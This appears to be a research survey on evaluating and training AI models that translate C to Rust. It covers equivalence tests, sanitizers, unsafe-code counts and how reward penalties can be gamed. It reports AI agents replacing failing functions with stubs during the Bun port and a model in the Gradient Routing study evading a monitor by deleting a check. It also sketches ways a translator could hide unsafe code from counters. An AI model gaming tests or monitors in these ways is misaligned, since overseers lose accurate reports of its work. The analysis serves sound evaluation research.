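| Triggers undefined behaviour | Cannot be sure of matching it | 3 |
| Stops at the first zero byte in the input | Processes all of the input | 3 |
| Splits a long line and runs the second part as a new command | Processes the line whole | 2 |
| Silently cuts off long input | Processes all of the input | 2 |
| Accepts text that merely starts with a number | Reports illegal input | 2 |
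| Does something nobody specified with an empty search pattern or city name | Asks for another pattern, or rejects the name | 2 |

Schesch and Ernst consider the Rust arguably better in the nine cases about input processing and the two about unspecified behaviour. The C program's running the end of a long line as a command is hard to defend. The Rust's rejection of text that starts with a number is more debatable, because a settings file containing "80px" would work with the C program but fail with the Rust. The test harness counted all these differences as errors.

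The agent's improvement may have been unintentional. Rust's standard function for reading a line accepts any length, so ordinary Rust code loses the C program's length limit unless the translator notices and restores it. Under a reward for byte-identical output, a model would have to learn to add such limits or call the C input functions through the FFI.

### Tests that disagree with the C

Tests can also require behaviour that the C program never had. ACTOR passed 26 CRUST-Bench projects only when it had access to the benchmark's tests. Schesch and Ernst compared the failing tests with the C code and found that in 21 of these projects, the test expects a value that the C code does not produce. The translations of the other five contained real errors.

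In one of the 21, the Simple_Config library prints a newline after each entry. Its original C test compares only the beginning of the output, so the newline doesn't matter. The benchmark's Rust test compares the whole output with a constant that has no newline, so a faithful translation fails. In another, a mathematics library meets its accuracy target only because the C code calculates in 80-bit arithmetic. The benchmark's interface uses 64-bit numbers, which can't represent results that precisely.

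A translator that works only from the C source can't infer these expectations. One that can see the tests can change the Rust to satisfy them, which raises its score but makes the translation less faithful to the C. This isn't necessarily gaming, since a test can be a legitimate specification. But scores with and without access to the tests measure different things, and a training reward based on such tests would teach a model to follow the expected values over the source code.

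### The case for copying, and its cost

People and other programs come to depend on what software actually does, including its quirks. The developers of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, found this when they used Claude to port about 535,000 lines from Zig to Rust. Zig, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (jarred, 2026) describes an old helper function that ignored the last byte when it converted an odd number of bytes into 16-bit units. Its Rust replacement panicked instead, so reading certain text files crashed the program. The developers went back to ignoring the byte.

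Unreviewed fixes also make translation errors harder to find. In the 26 CRUST-Bench projects, a translator allowed to blame the tests for any mismatch would have been right 21 times and wrong five times, leaving those five errors in the code. Rewarding a model for either passing tests or explaining its failures would encourage it to blame the tests every time.

Exact copying, however, preserves the vulnerabilities that the project set out to remove. The effect of a copied bug depends on whether the new language catches it. Bun's developers also ported an off-by-one error, in which code used index 4095, one position past the end of an array. They had compiled the Zig version without bounds checks on macOS and Linux, so it could have written past the array, whereas the Rust version panicked.

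The error was practically unreachable until the port left a placeholder block size of 64 where the original used a much larger one. This lowered the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects exceeded the new limit. The developers counted the crash as one of 19 known regressions, all since fixed. It was a regression for users whose builds stopped working, but the alternative was silent memory corruption. A build in Zig's safety-checked mode, which Bun used only on Windows, would also have panicked.

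A rewrite can aim for both compatibility and safety if it does not have to reproduce the C program's memory errors. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes using AI to rewrite giflib, a C library for GIF images, in Rust to reduce memory-safety vulnerabilities. According to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026), the project preserved compatibility and performance, and showed that AI translations still need human oversight. Differential fuzzing feeds generated inputs to both versions and compares the results. If a malicious image makes the C version write out of bounds, a difference is intended, because the rewrite is meant to prevent such writes.

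### Whether known vulnerabilities survive translation

Several researchers have translated C programs with known bugs to see whether the bugs remain in the Rust. For *C-to-Rust Fallacy*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) took 116 small programs from the Juliet Test Suite, a US government collection of programs with deliberate bugs. The bugs included null-pointer use, use-after-free and buffer overflows. They ran four translation tools on each program and had a language model repair compiler errors, which left 413 Rust programs that compiled. The original bug was gone from 236 of these and remained in 177.

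| Tool | Programs that compiled | Original bug removed |
|---|---|---|
| Crown | 105 | 4 (4%) |
| C2Rust-analyze | 87 | 39 (45%) |
| C2SaferRust | 105 | 84 (80%) |
| FLOURINE | 116 | 109 (94%) |

Crown and C2Rust-analyze apply program analysis to C2Rust's output. Crown converts a pointer only when its analysis finds the change safe, which almost never happened in these programs. Most of the bugs that C2SaferRust kept come from its fallback to unsafe code. FLOURINE has a language model translate the C directly. The programs are tiny and the tools date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are better evidence about the methods than about current systems.

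The tools also introduced 77 bugs that the C code did not have. In one, the C code used `alloca` inside an `if` block to reserve temporary memory, which stays available until the function returns. C2Rust replaced this with a vector that Rust frees at the end of the block, so the rest of the function used freed memory. C2Rust's developers have since fixed the bug.

Another 46 of the new bugs were panics that crossed from Rust into C code, which Chen and colleagues classify as undefined behaviour. They sometimes count the same panic as both a removed bug and a new one. Since version 1.81, Rust has stopped the program when a panic would leave an `extern "C"` function, so a current compiler turns many of these into plain crashes. An attacker who can trigger such a crash can still take a server down. In 63 of the 236 successful cases, the translation had explicit error handling instead.

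Translation into entirely safe Rust did better on a larger program. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) put 20 historical vulnerabilities back into mujs, a JavaScript interpreter with about 17,000 lines of C. Translating it with their system, Reboot, removed the buffer overflows and use-after-free bugs.

Integer overflow survives translation more easily, because Rust's release builds don't check for it by default. Farrukh and colleagues scanned the 2,653 C programs in their SafeTrans study with a verification tool and found 10,375 potential flaws, including 2,859 arithmetic overflows. They inspected translations by hand and found that the overflows often carried over. Only 0.15% of the correct translations used Rust's checked arithmetic functions. But the consequences are usually milder in safe Rust. If an overflow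 produces too small an array, a later write past its end panics instead of corrupting memory.

The C and Rust versions of Klaus's video parser can both record the same wrong frame size. They calculate it from the bits per pixel, the width and the height. At 32 bits per pixel, a frame of 16,384 by 8,192 pixels has exactly 2³² bits, which wraps around to zero, so both versions record zero bytes instead of about 537 million. The error doesn't corrupt memory, but it can stop video from starting, and on some kernels the failure is worse. An equivalence test could not have found the error, because the two versions produce the same value. Klaus noticed it by looking at the value itself, after a mismatch between the versions had drawn attention to the calculation.

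### Filtering the comparison with sanitizers

An evaluator can approximate U with sanitizers, which are compiler options that add runtime checks to a program. AddressSanitizer reports many out-of-bounds accesses and uses of freed memory. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer reports signed overflow and several other errors. The evaluator compiles the C once with its production settings and again with sanitizers, then runs every test input through both builds. The production build supplies the expected output, and the sanitizers identify inputs on which that output can't be trusted.

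There are two ways to treat the flagged inputs. The evaluator can exclude them, as Hassnain did when counting translation errors. Or it can score them separately, by ignoring what the C printed and checking only that the Rust handles the input without a memory error. For a full buffer tested at index 2 and index 4, where the C happens to return 0 at index 4, the scores would be:

| Translation | Plain comparison | Flagged input excluded | Safety score on the flagged input |
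|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pointers | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| `Vec` lookup that panics on a bad index | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Stub that always panics | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

The plain comparison scores the raw-pointer translation higher. Excluding the flagged input removes the penalty for safe code but leaves the two working translations tied. Only the separate safety score ranks the safe one higher. That score also gives the stub full marks, so it should count only for translations that pass the ordinary equivalence tests.

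These results follow from the scoring rules. No published C-to-Rust training run appears to have used such a separate score, though the parts for one exist. Klaus's team deliberately gave the C and Rust versions of the video parser the bug that caused a 2024 kernel vulnerability. On the same input, AddressSanitizer reported an out-of-bounds write in the C version, and the Rust version panicked. Klaus treats a panic on malformed input as the intended result and is working on a proof that well-formed input never causes one. A reward should also distinguish malformed from well-formed input, since a panic on ordinary input is a failure.

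The evaluator has to run the Rust under a sanitizer too, or the raw-pointer version would look safe whenever it didn't crash. Any remaining C that the Rust calls must also be compiled with the sanitizer, because AddressSanitizer checks memory accesses only in code compiled with it. The evaluator should also choose the inputs, because an agent that writes its own tests could favour inputs that the sanitizer flags and so avoid having its output compared.

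### What sanitizers miss

A clean sanitizer run doesn't prove that an input belongs to U. For example, AddressSanitizer doesn't report a read of the buffer's unfilled slot, because the slot lies inside the array's memory. MemorySanitizer can detect the use of uninitialised data, but it needs nearly all of the program's libraries to be compiled with it. AddressSanitizer can also miss an index large enough to land inside another valid object.

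Some bugs appear only under conditions that tests rarely create. For example, `buf_push` doesn't check whether `realloc` succeeded, so it writes through a null pointer when the computer runs out of memory. Chen and colleagues had similar bugs in their collection and checked those translations by hand, since an ordinary run never triggers the bugs.

Rust has its own rules as well. AddressSanitizer isn't designed to detect violations of Rust's borrowing rules. Miri, a tool that runs Rust code step by step and looks for undefined behaviour, catches many of them but doesn't support many C functions. Chen and colleagues therefore used both. Farrukh and colleagues ran Miri and two other Rust checkers on their translations, and none reported a vulnerability. Their manual review then found a crash in a translated database index. The C loop counted down to make room for a new entry:

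```c
for (i = leaf->num_keys; i > insertion_point; i--)
```

GPT-4o had written the Rust loop over a range with its ends in the wrong order:

```rust
for i in ((*leaf).num_keys..insertion_point).rev()
```

With one existing key and an insertion at position 0, the loop's range was 1 to 0, which is empty, so the loop never ran. This left a pointer null, and a later search followed it. The translation introduced this error, and comparing the Rust with the C program on an input that triggered it would have caught it.

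A filter can also exclude too many inputs. Signed overflow is defined in the kernel's video parser, so an evaluator who discarded every input that triggers it would skip comparisons that should count.

### Declaring deviations

Sanitizers can't settle whether an empty city name should be valid. Somebody has to decide, and first needs to know that the translation changed it. Klaus's team tags and documents every place where the Rust departs from the C, so that a reviewer can check each one. For the buffer, such a record might look like this:

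```
Where:      buf_get
Condition:  i >= len
C:          reads memory that holds no element
Rust:       panics
Reason:     memory error in the C
```

A reward can use these records in place of a general instruction to copy or fix bugs. Any mismatch the translator has not declared counts as an error. A declared mismatch is acceptable if the Rust behaves as the record describes, differs from the C only under the stated condition, and the program's owner has approved the change. When the stated reason is a memory error, an evaluator can check part of the claim automatically by running the C under a sanitizer on inputs that meet the condition. In this example, reading index 4 of a full buffer would confirm the claim, but checking index 3 of a buffer with three elements would need MemorySanitizer or a person.

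Without approval, a translator could declare its own mistakes as improvements, or write a condition so broad that it covers most inputs. Having to review every record also gives the evaluator a reason to prefer translations with few deviations. Using declarations in a reward is a proposal; Klaus's team used them for auditing, on a single parser.

Developers can sometimes avoid the conflict by fixing the C first. Klaus sent a patch for the frame-size error to the Linux maintainers and learned that someone else had reported the problem ten days earlier with a better fix. Klaus withdrew the patch, reviewed the other one, and found that the size could still be zero in one case, which a further series of patches addresses. Once the C is correct, an equivalence test rewards a translator for copying it. In the buffer example, developers would add a bounds check to the C version of `buf_get` and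 decide what it returns for a bad index. The test could then include index 4, and the raw-pointer translation of the old code would fail it.

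## Counting unsafe code, and what a penalty on the count rewards

Equivalence tests give a raw-pointer translation and a safe one the same score, so an obvious remedy is to subtract something from the reward for unsafe code. That requires a number. Okhravi and colleagues include use of the `unsafe` keyword in TRACTOR's safety evaluation but call quantifying it "a subtle question". Published studies use at least seven counts:

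| Count | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Unsafe blocks | Each `unsafe { ... }` in the code, however long |
| Unsafe lines | Lines inside unsafe blocks and, in some studies, inside unsafe functions |
| Unsafe functions | Functions declared `unsafe fn`, which callers can use only from unsafe code |
| Raw-pointer declarations | Variables, parameters and fields with a raw-pointer type |
| Raw-pointer dereferences | Reads and writes through raw pointers |
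| Unsafe calls | Function calls inside unsafe code |
| Unsafe casts | Type conversions inside unsafe code |

### One function, several scores

Suppose the buffer library also has a function that adds up its elements. Here are two raw-pointer translations of it:

```rust
// Version 1
pub unsafe fn buf_sum(b: *const Buf) -> i32 {
    let len = (*b).len;
    let mut total = 0;
    for i in 0..len {
        total += *(*b).data.add(i);
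    }
    total
}

// Version 2
pub fn buf_sum(b: *const Buf) -> i32 {
    let len = unsafe { (*b).len };
    let mut total = 0;
    for i in 0..len {
        total += unsafe { *(*b).data.add(i) };
    }
    total
}
```

When they run, the two versions do exactly the same thing, but they score differently:

| Count | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe functions | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe blocks | 0 | 2 |
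| Lines in unsafe blocks or functions | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Raw-pointer dereferences | 3 | 3 |
| Unsafe calls | 1 | 1 |

The unsafe share falls from 100% to 25%, but version 2 is the worse translation. It is unsound because its signature lets safe code pass an invalid pointer, while version 1 requires the caller to write `unsafe`.

The number of `unsafe` blocks can also rise when the code improves. Porting a function moves `unsafe` from its declaration into narrow blocks around foreign calls. Sartakov left the raw unsafe count out of the iodine results because it would have penalised correct refactoring.

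Even "unsafe lines" has more than one meaning. *Beyond Source Code* (2026) counts the lines that unsafe blocks span, each only once even where blocks are nested. Under a literal reading of that definition, version 1 has no unsafe lines.

### C2SaferRust's five counts

The most widely reused set of counts comes from C2SaferRust, a tool that rewrites C2Rust's output. *C2SAFERRUST* (Nitin, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) counts raw-pointer declarations, raw-pointer dereferences, unsafe lines, unsafe calls and unsafe casts. The unsafe lines include the bodies of unsafe functions.

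The system works in small pieces and translates each function before its callers, because a caller can't be entirely safe while it still calls unsafe code. When a function's signature may change, the prompt includes its call sites so that the model can update them too. The system then compiles the program and runs its tests. GPT-4o mini had five attempts at each piece before the system fell back to the unsafe version.

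On seven Unix utilities, the counts fell by these averages:

| Count | All functions | Only functions that the tests run |
|---|---|---|
| Raw-pointer declarations | 25% | 13% |
| Raw-pointer dereferences | 22% | 13% |
| Unsafe lines | 24% | 14% |
| Unsafe calls | 8% | 7% |
| Unsafe casts | 30% | 29% |

The tests run only 314 of the 1,210 functions. For all seven programs combined, subtracting one set of line counts from the other shows that unsafe lines fell by 36% in the functions the tests never run, compared with 13% in the ones they do. The untested functions may be easier to rewrite. But a rewrite of an untested function only has to compile, so some of the larger fall may come from code that no longer does what the C did.

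Unsafe calls fell least because C2SaferRust keeps calling C functions from unsafe blocks. In `simple_cat`, part of the `cat` utility, the model replaced a pointer and a separate size with a slice. This makes the function safer, because safe callers can no longer pass the wrong size. The function still needs three unsafe blocks to call older functions such as `safe_read`.

One count, of raw-pointer declarations in the tested functions of `pwd`, rose from 38 to 40 instead of falling. Nitin and colleagues attribute this to the counting method, which includes a pointer stored in a named variable but not the same pointer passed directly to a function. A translator could therefore lower the count by passing pointers directly instead of storing them in variables first.

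The counts can also move in opposite directions across a whole program. When Laertes, the rule-based pointer rewriter, processed a small URL parser, raw-pointer dereferences fell from 60 to 2, but unsafe lines rose from 845 to 1,002 and unsafe casts from 648 to 1,167. This result would score as a near-complete success under a reward based on dereferences, but as a step backwards under one based on lines or casts.

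Dehghan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust*, also report 1,002 unsafe lines for Laertes on this parser, but 1,490 for C2Rust's original output, so by their figures Laertes reduced the unsafe lines. The two studies may have used different versions of C2Rust. If so, even the direction of a change can depend on the baseline.

Dehghan and colleagues found errors in earlier counting tools as well. Some searched the source text for patterns, and C2SaferRust's counter couldn't measure code inside a struct's methods. In idiomatic Rust, `buf_get(b, i)` would become the method call `b.get(i)`, and that counter would miss any unsafe code that moved into the method.

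The translator shouldn't do the counting either. *LLM4C2Rust* (2026) compares language models' own estimates of three unsafe counts with compiler-verified figures. GPT-4o accurately tracked the improvements in `cat` and `split`, while o3-mini was noticeably less accurate and tended to be overconfident.

### Ratios and the length of the program

Schesch and Ernst report 14,791 unsafe constructs in ACTOR's output, or about one for every four lines, and an unsafe share of 50% for ACTOR with Kiro. The two figures cover largely the same translations but count different things. An unsafe function adds all its lines to the unsafe share, including lines that only do arithmetic, while a single line can contain several constructs.

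The share also depends on how much Rust the translator writes. On the 38 small programs and libraries that the benchmark calls "organic", C2Rust and ACTOR with Kiro both passed every test:

| | Lines of Rust | Unsafe share | Unsafe lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTOR with Kiro | about 3,000 | 38% | about 1,100 |
| C2Rust | about 9,000 | 33% | about 3,000 |

C2Rust's output contains nearly three times as many unsafe lines, but it is also three times as long, so it is slightly safer by unsafe share. C2Rust follows fixed rules, so it isn't gaming the measure, but a model rewarded for a low unsafe share could learn to write longer programs.

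Dividing by the lines of C avoids this, because the translator can't change the C. The original programs have 2,455 lines, so ACTOR has about 0.5 unsafe lines per line of C and C2Rust has about 1.2. *Beyond Source Code* uses the same denominator for its style warnings.

Percentages of unsafe code from different studies are hard to compare for similar reasons. *AdaTrans* reports that 97.94% of the lines C2Rust generates are inside unsafe blocks, while Schesch and Ernst report 70% for the whole TRACTOR benchmark. The studies used different programs and may have counted unsafe code differently.

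### What `forbid(unsafe_code)` catches

Developers can also ban unsafe code entirely by putting the line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` at the top of a crate, which makes the build fail if the crate contains any. According to the Rust Project's *Static UNSAFE_CODE*, the underlying check also catches some other constructs that can be unsound, including the attributes `no_mangle`, `export_name` and `link_section`, which control the names and placement of symbols in the compiled file. The Rust Project includes the first two because the linker's behaviour is undefined if two libraries export the same symbol name.

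The rule therefore rejects some code that has no unsafe block. The C-compatible `buf_new` from the earlier example only creates a `Vec`-based buffer and returns its address, but it needs `no_mangle` so that C code can call it by name. A crate that exports C functions this way can't use the setting, which is one reason to keep C wrappers in a separate crate, as Intel does.

The setting has a weaker form, `deny`, which individual files can override. Nothing inside the crate can override `forbid`, as the blog post *forbid means forbid, until linkme needs a word* explains. An agent that can edit the crate could still delete the `forbid` line, so an evaluator should restore it before the final build.

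The main gap is dependencies, because the setting applies to only one crate, while Intel's statement of Rust's guarantee requires that the code "and all its dependencies" avoid `unsafe`. Almost no program literally meets that condition, because the standard library uses unsafe code to implement `Vec`. In practice, developers trust widely reviewed libraries and need to check other dependencies more carefully, particularly any crate the translator wrote.

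The setting also allows raw pointers as long as the code never dereferences them. A translation can therefore pass the check with raw pointers still in its structures and signatures, so a pointer count adds some information about style even when the unsafe count is zero.

Macros, which generate code during compilation, are harder to predict. The compiler's test file, available as Debian's *lint-unsafe-code.rs*, requires an error for an unsafe block generated by a macro in the same file. The blog post describes an attribute from an outside crate, linkme, that triggers the check because it generates a `link_section`. However, the compiler suppresses many warnings about code from other crates' macros, so an evaluator should expand the macros and inspect the result.

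### Lowering the count without making the code safer

Merging unsafe blocks lowers their count. Version 2 of `buf_sum` has two, and putting its whole body inside one would halve the count. Doing so would also raise the number of unsafe lines, so a score that used both counts would reward merging less. No C-to-Rust study appears to report a translator merging blocks to improve its score.

Removing line breaks lowers the number of unsafe lines. Nitin and colleagues point this out and say they assume the tools "do not attempt to game the metrics". That assumption was reasonable for their comparison, because none of the tools received a reward for the counts, but it would be a poor one in a training run. Running Rust's standard code formatter before counting would undo most such edits.

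Moving unsafe code to another crate can bring the count for the main program to zero. Consider a helper crate with this function:

```rust
pub fn read_i32(addr: usize) -> i32 { unsafe { *(addr as *const i32) } }
```

The main program can store every C pointer as an integer and call a helper crate's `read_i32(data + 4 * i)` wherever the C reads an array element. The program passes `forbid(unsafe_code)` and reads out of bounds just as the C does. Even if the evaluator counts the helper crate, one read function and one write function could support thousands of lines of transliterated C. This example is an inference from the rules of the language, and published C-to-Rust studies don't appear to report an agent doing it. A macro can also hide an unsafe operation from a counter that searches the source text, but this too is an inference.

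Studies have measured the change from version 1 to version 2, in which a function loses the `unsafe` in its signature but keeps pointer operations inside. *Where Does the Performance Go?* (2026) presents PERFR, a system that makes translated Rust run faster. Across 12 projects, PERFR reduced the fraction of functions declared unsafe from 99.8% to 60.5%. After the signatures had changed, its optimisation step removed 18% of the remaining pointer arithmetic and 10% of the remaining dereferences. The new signatures may all be sound, since a safe function can legitimately contain unsafe code that checks its inputs, but the fraction of functions declared unsafe would fall by the same amount if some were unsound.

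A correct translation can also leave a count high. In the *ENCRUST* evaluation on Unix utilities, unsafe lines fell by 46%, but unsafe calls fell by only 7% because each temporary wrapper is an unsafe call site. Another system, EvoC2Rust, had lower totals on three of the counts, but its output didn't compile for any of the seven programs, so those totals mean little.

A count of zero is more informative than a low one, because merging blocks, joining lines or adding safe code can't turn a positive count into zero. *SpeC2Rust* reports no unsafe code in any of its eight projects and treats this as its main safety result. With a zero count, an evaluator still has to check the dependencies and whether the program works, but has no unsafe code in the translation itself to check for soundness.

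### Subtracting the unsafe share from the reward

The simplest penalty subtracts a multiple of the unsafe share from the pass rate:

```
R = pass rate - λ × unsafe share
```

The weight λ sets the size of the penalty for unsafe code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has three translations. The safe one passes 90% of the tests and has no unsafe code. The transliteration passes every test, but 70% of its code is unsafe. The third passes every test by keeping its pointer operations behind a few unsound safe wrappers, which make up 2% of its lines.

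| Translation | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 | λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, with some errors | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Transliteration | 0.93 | 0.65 | −0.40 | −3.20 |
| Unsound wrappers | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

Even a modest penalty ranks the safe translation above the transliteration, as the designer intended, because λ only has to exceed 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14. But the unsound wrappers beat the transliteration for every positive λ, and the safe translation until λ reaches 0.1/0.02, or 5. For any λ between 0 and 5, the highest reward therefore goes to a program that can still corrupt memory and now looks safe to its callers.

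A λ above 5 would rank the safe translation first, but it would also penalize necessary unsafe code. With λ at 6, a correct drop-in library with 8% of its lines unsafe at the C boundary would score 0.52, while a stub that always returns `true` and passes 60% of the tests would score 0.60. A model could also offset the higher penalty by adding safe lines to the program, which lowers the wrappers' unsafe share. The wrappers score higher than the safe translation as long as λ is below d/u, where d is the safe translation's shortfall in pass rate and u is the wrappers' unsafe share. Doubling the program's length with safe lines halves u and raises this threshold from 5 to 10.

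The penalty works better when the model can write safe code that passes every test, because d is then zero and the safe translation scores higher for any positive λ. The incentive to hide unsafe code is therefore strongest on the functions that are hardest for the model to translate safely.

GRPO computes each translation's advantage by subtracting its group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If every translation in a group passes all its tests, only the penalties differ, and λ cancels out of the advantages. Suppose three translations have an unsafe share of 20% and a fourth has 19% because it puts two unsafe statements on one line. The fourth gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, whether λ is 0.01 or 10. A small λ keeps the penalty from outweighing correctness, but it does not stop the model from learning to remove line breaks.

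All of this follows from the formula, but no published training run yet shows which of these translations a penalised model would learn to write.

### Gradient Routing: a penalty that led to undetected hacks

The closest experimental evidence comes from *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic game where the model combines given numbers into a target, using each number once. The model returned a solution and the test that checked it, and it earned full reward if the solution passed that test. It could cheat by making the test pass trivially, by deleting the check that each number appears once, or by substituting an easier problem. A monitor detected every trivial test but did not detect the other two kinds of cheating.

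Without a penalty, the model learned to write trivial tests most of the time. When Ward and colleagues penalised the outputs that the monitor flagged, trivial tests disappeared, but the model deleted the number check in about 26% of its attempts. Every penalty size they tried gave a similar result. A developer who saw only the monitor's reports might have concluded that the model had stopped cheating.

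In C-to-Rust translation, the unsafe count would serve as the monitor. The count is high for a transliteration and low for an unsound wrapper, and both can pass every test. A model that already occasionally writes both could shift from transliterations to unsound wrappers in the same way. The game's model was already deleting the number check in 1.6% of its attempts before reinforcement learning began, so training had an existing behavior to amplify.

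Differences between the settings limit the comparison. Ward and colleagues chose environments and monitors in which penalties would have this effect, and they say they did not measure how often it happens in practice, so the 26% is not an estimate for C-to-Rust training. A translator also usually can't edit the tests that score it, whereas the model in the game had to return the test with its answer.

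The size of the penalty could matter more in translation than in the game. The game's monitor did not detect the second trick at all, so raising the penalty had no effect on it. An unsound wrapper still contains the word `unsafe`, so it incurs a small penalty. A larger λ would therefore have some effect until the model found a form that the count misses entirely, such as the helper crate.

Ward and colleagues' remedy keeps the monitor out of the reward. During training they add two small sets of parameters to the model and let flagged outputs update only one set, which they delete afterwards. In the arithmetic game this reduced cheating of all kinds to 1.6% of attempts, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. The method can fail because what the deleted parameters learn from flagged cheating may not carry over to unflagged cheating. In one of their smaller environments, the trained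 model still cheated about 60% of the time when they swapped which tricks the monitor could detect. For translation, the method would depend on whether obvious raw-pointer code and unsound wrappers are similar enough for the same parameters to learn both, which nobody appears to have tested.

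## Safe-looking functions that hide unsafe behaviour

In the penalty calculation, the program with the highest reward kept its pointer operations inside functions that look safe to their callers but aren't. Rust programmers call such functions unsound. *A Trace-based Approach for Code Safety Analysis* (2025) defines soundness formally. In words, the definition is:

```
A safe function f is sound if and only if
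no program that calls f and contains no unsafe code has undefined behaviour.
```

The program may still call functions that contain unsafe code, such as those of `Vec`, provided those functions are also sound. "No program" includes programs that nobody would sensibly write. LWN's version of the requirement is that no combination of arguments to the safe function may cause undefined behaviour in the unsafe code behind it.

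### An unsound buffer

This version of the buffer keeps C's three fields and gives them Rust methods:

```rust
pub struct Buf { data: *mut i32, len: usize, cap: usize }

impl Buf {
    // new and push manage the array as the C version does
    pub fn get(&self, i: usize) -> i32 { unsafe { *self.data.add(i) } }
}
```

The lookup does the same thing as the raw-pointer `buf_get`, but the word `unsafe` has moved from the signature into the body. A program in another crate can now use it like this:

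```rust
#![forbid(unsafe_code)]
use buffer::Buf;

fn main() {
    let mut b = Buf::new();
    for v in [10, 20, 30] { b.push(v); }
    println!("{}", b.get(4));
}
```

The program compiles because 4 is a valid `usize` and the signature of `get` sets no other condition. The lookup then reads the four bytes just past the 16-byte array, as in C2Rust's translation. This read is undefined behaviour, even though the program's own crate forbids unsafe code.

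If `get` had been declared as an `unsafe fn`, the caller would have had to write `unsafe { b.get(4) }`. A reviewer could then search for the `unsafe` keyword, find every call and check each index. The safe signature removes those markers, so someone reviewing `main` has no reason to open `get`, and a programmer who later adds another call gets no warning from the compiler.

A bounds check repairs the function:

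```rust
pub fn get(&self, i: usize) -> Option<i32> {
    if i < self.len { Some(unsafe { *self.data.add(i) }) } else { None }
}
```

This is sound only if `len` is always right. C callers can change any field of a structure they can see, so a literal translation might declare the field as `pub len`. Safe code could then set `b.len = 1000` and read index 500. The unsafe block would be the same whether or not `len` is public, so a reviewer has to read everything that can change `len`, including code with no `unsafe` in it.

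### Lifetimes, globals and threads

A function can also promise that a reference stays valid for longer than it does:

```rust
pub fn as_slice<'a>(&self) -> &'a [i32] {
    unsafe { std::slice::from_raw_parts(self.data, self.len) }
}
```

The lifetime `'a` says how long the returned slice remains valid. Nothing connects it to the buffer, so the caller can choose any lifetime, even the whole run of the program. A safe caller can take the slice, push until the array moves, and then read freed memory. This is the use-after-free that the borrow checker prevents in the `Vec` version. Deleting `'a` from the signature ties the slice to the buffer, and the compiler then rejects a push while the slice is in use. (The function also has to handle an empty buffer separately, because its `data` pointer is null and a Rust slice can't have a null address.)

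Global variables cause trouble when a program has several threads. C programs often keep a counter in one:

```rust
static mut NEXT_ID: i32 = 0;

pub fn next_id() -> i32 { unsafe { NEXT_ID += 1; NEXT_ID } }
```

This works with one thread. If two threads call `next_id` at the same time, they race to change the same memory, which is undefined behaviour, even though neither caller had to write `unsafe`. Tests taken from a single-threaded C program would never reveal the race. Rust's `AtomicI32` type does the same job safely.

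A translator can also make a false claim about threads directly. Rust uses two traits for this: `Send` marks types whose values may move to another thread, and `Sync` marks types that several threads may share. The compiler withholds both from a structure that contains a raw pointer, but a programmer can override it with one line:

```rust
unsafe impl Sync for Buf {}
```

For the repaired buffer the claim would be true, because `push` needs exclusive access. If a translator had written `push(&self, v: i32)` and changed the array through the raw pointer, the claim would let two threads push at once and both reallocate the same array. A translator might add the line anyway, because Rust accepts an ordinary global variable only if its type is `Sync`. Counting unsafe blocks and unsafe functions would miss the line, since it is in neither, but `forbid(unsafe_code)` would reject it.

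Even expert reviewers miss unsound functions. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes how Microsoft's FORGE Lab used an AI vulnerability scanner to find functions in the library that let entirely safe code cause undefined behaviour. The bugs came from unsafe code that relied on other code not panicking, on callers' implementations being correct, or on the underlying system. For the buffer, the second mistake might be a function that reserves room for the number of elements an iterator reports and then writes without checking, since an iterator written in safe Rust can report three elements and produce five.

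The definition of soundness also assumes a sound compiler, but Rust's type system is known to accept some safe code that can cause undefined behaviour. Rust's *Project Zero* is a plan to fix every known case. These bugs are obscure and have rarely if ever affected production systems. A translator could in principle exploit one and keep an unsafe count of zero, but no one appears to have reported this.

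### The Bun port

The best-documented port with unsound functions is that of Bun, a JavaScript runtime, which was translated from Zig rather than C. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the account of the port. He works at Anthropic, which acquired Bun in December 2025, and a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5 wrote much of the Rust. Sumner is therefore describing his employer's product, but the code is public and outsiders have examined it.

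Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Porting it to Rust took 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. By July the Rust version had about 780,000 lines. One agent translated each file and two others looked for mistakes. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so the same suite could run on both versions, with more than a million assertions on each platform. Sumner merged the port once every test passed and says that nobody skipped or deleted any. *Lessons learned* (michaellady, 2026), an outside analysis compiled with AI research agents, found that the team did recalibrate some tests. A few of these check that deeply nested input produces an error, and the Rust parsers can handle deeper nesting because they use less stack memory.

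Sumner wanted a transliteration, with Rust that looked as if a tool had mechanically converted it from Zig. The team would make the Rust more idiomatic after the first release. Developers who knew the Zig code could still navigate the new code, and reviewers could compare the two versions side by side. The transliteration isn't specification gaming, because the project was open about it and planned further work.

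One episode during the port comes closer. After a reorganisation exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, Sumner told the agents to get all the crates to compile, and they began replacing functions that had errors with stubs and adding long comments to justify workarounds. DepTrans learned to write stubs when compiling was its only training reward, whereas these agents did it in response to an instruction. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and the behaviour stopped within hours. The test suite would presumably have exposed many of the stubs later, but the program couldn't run yet.

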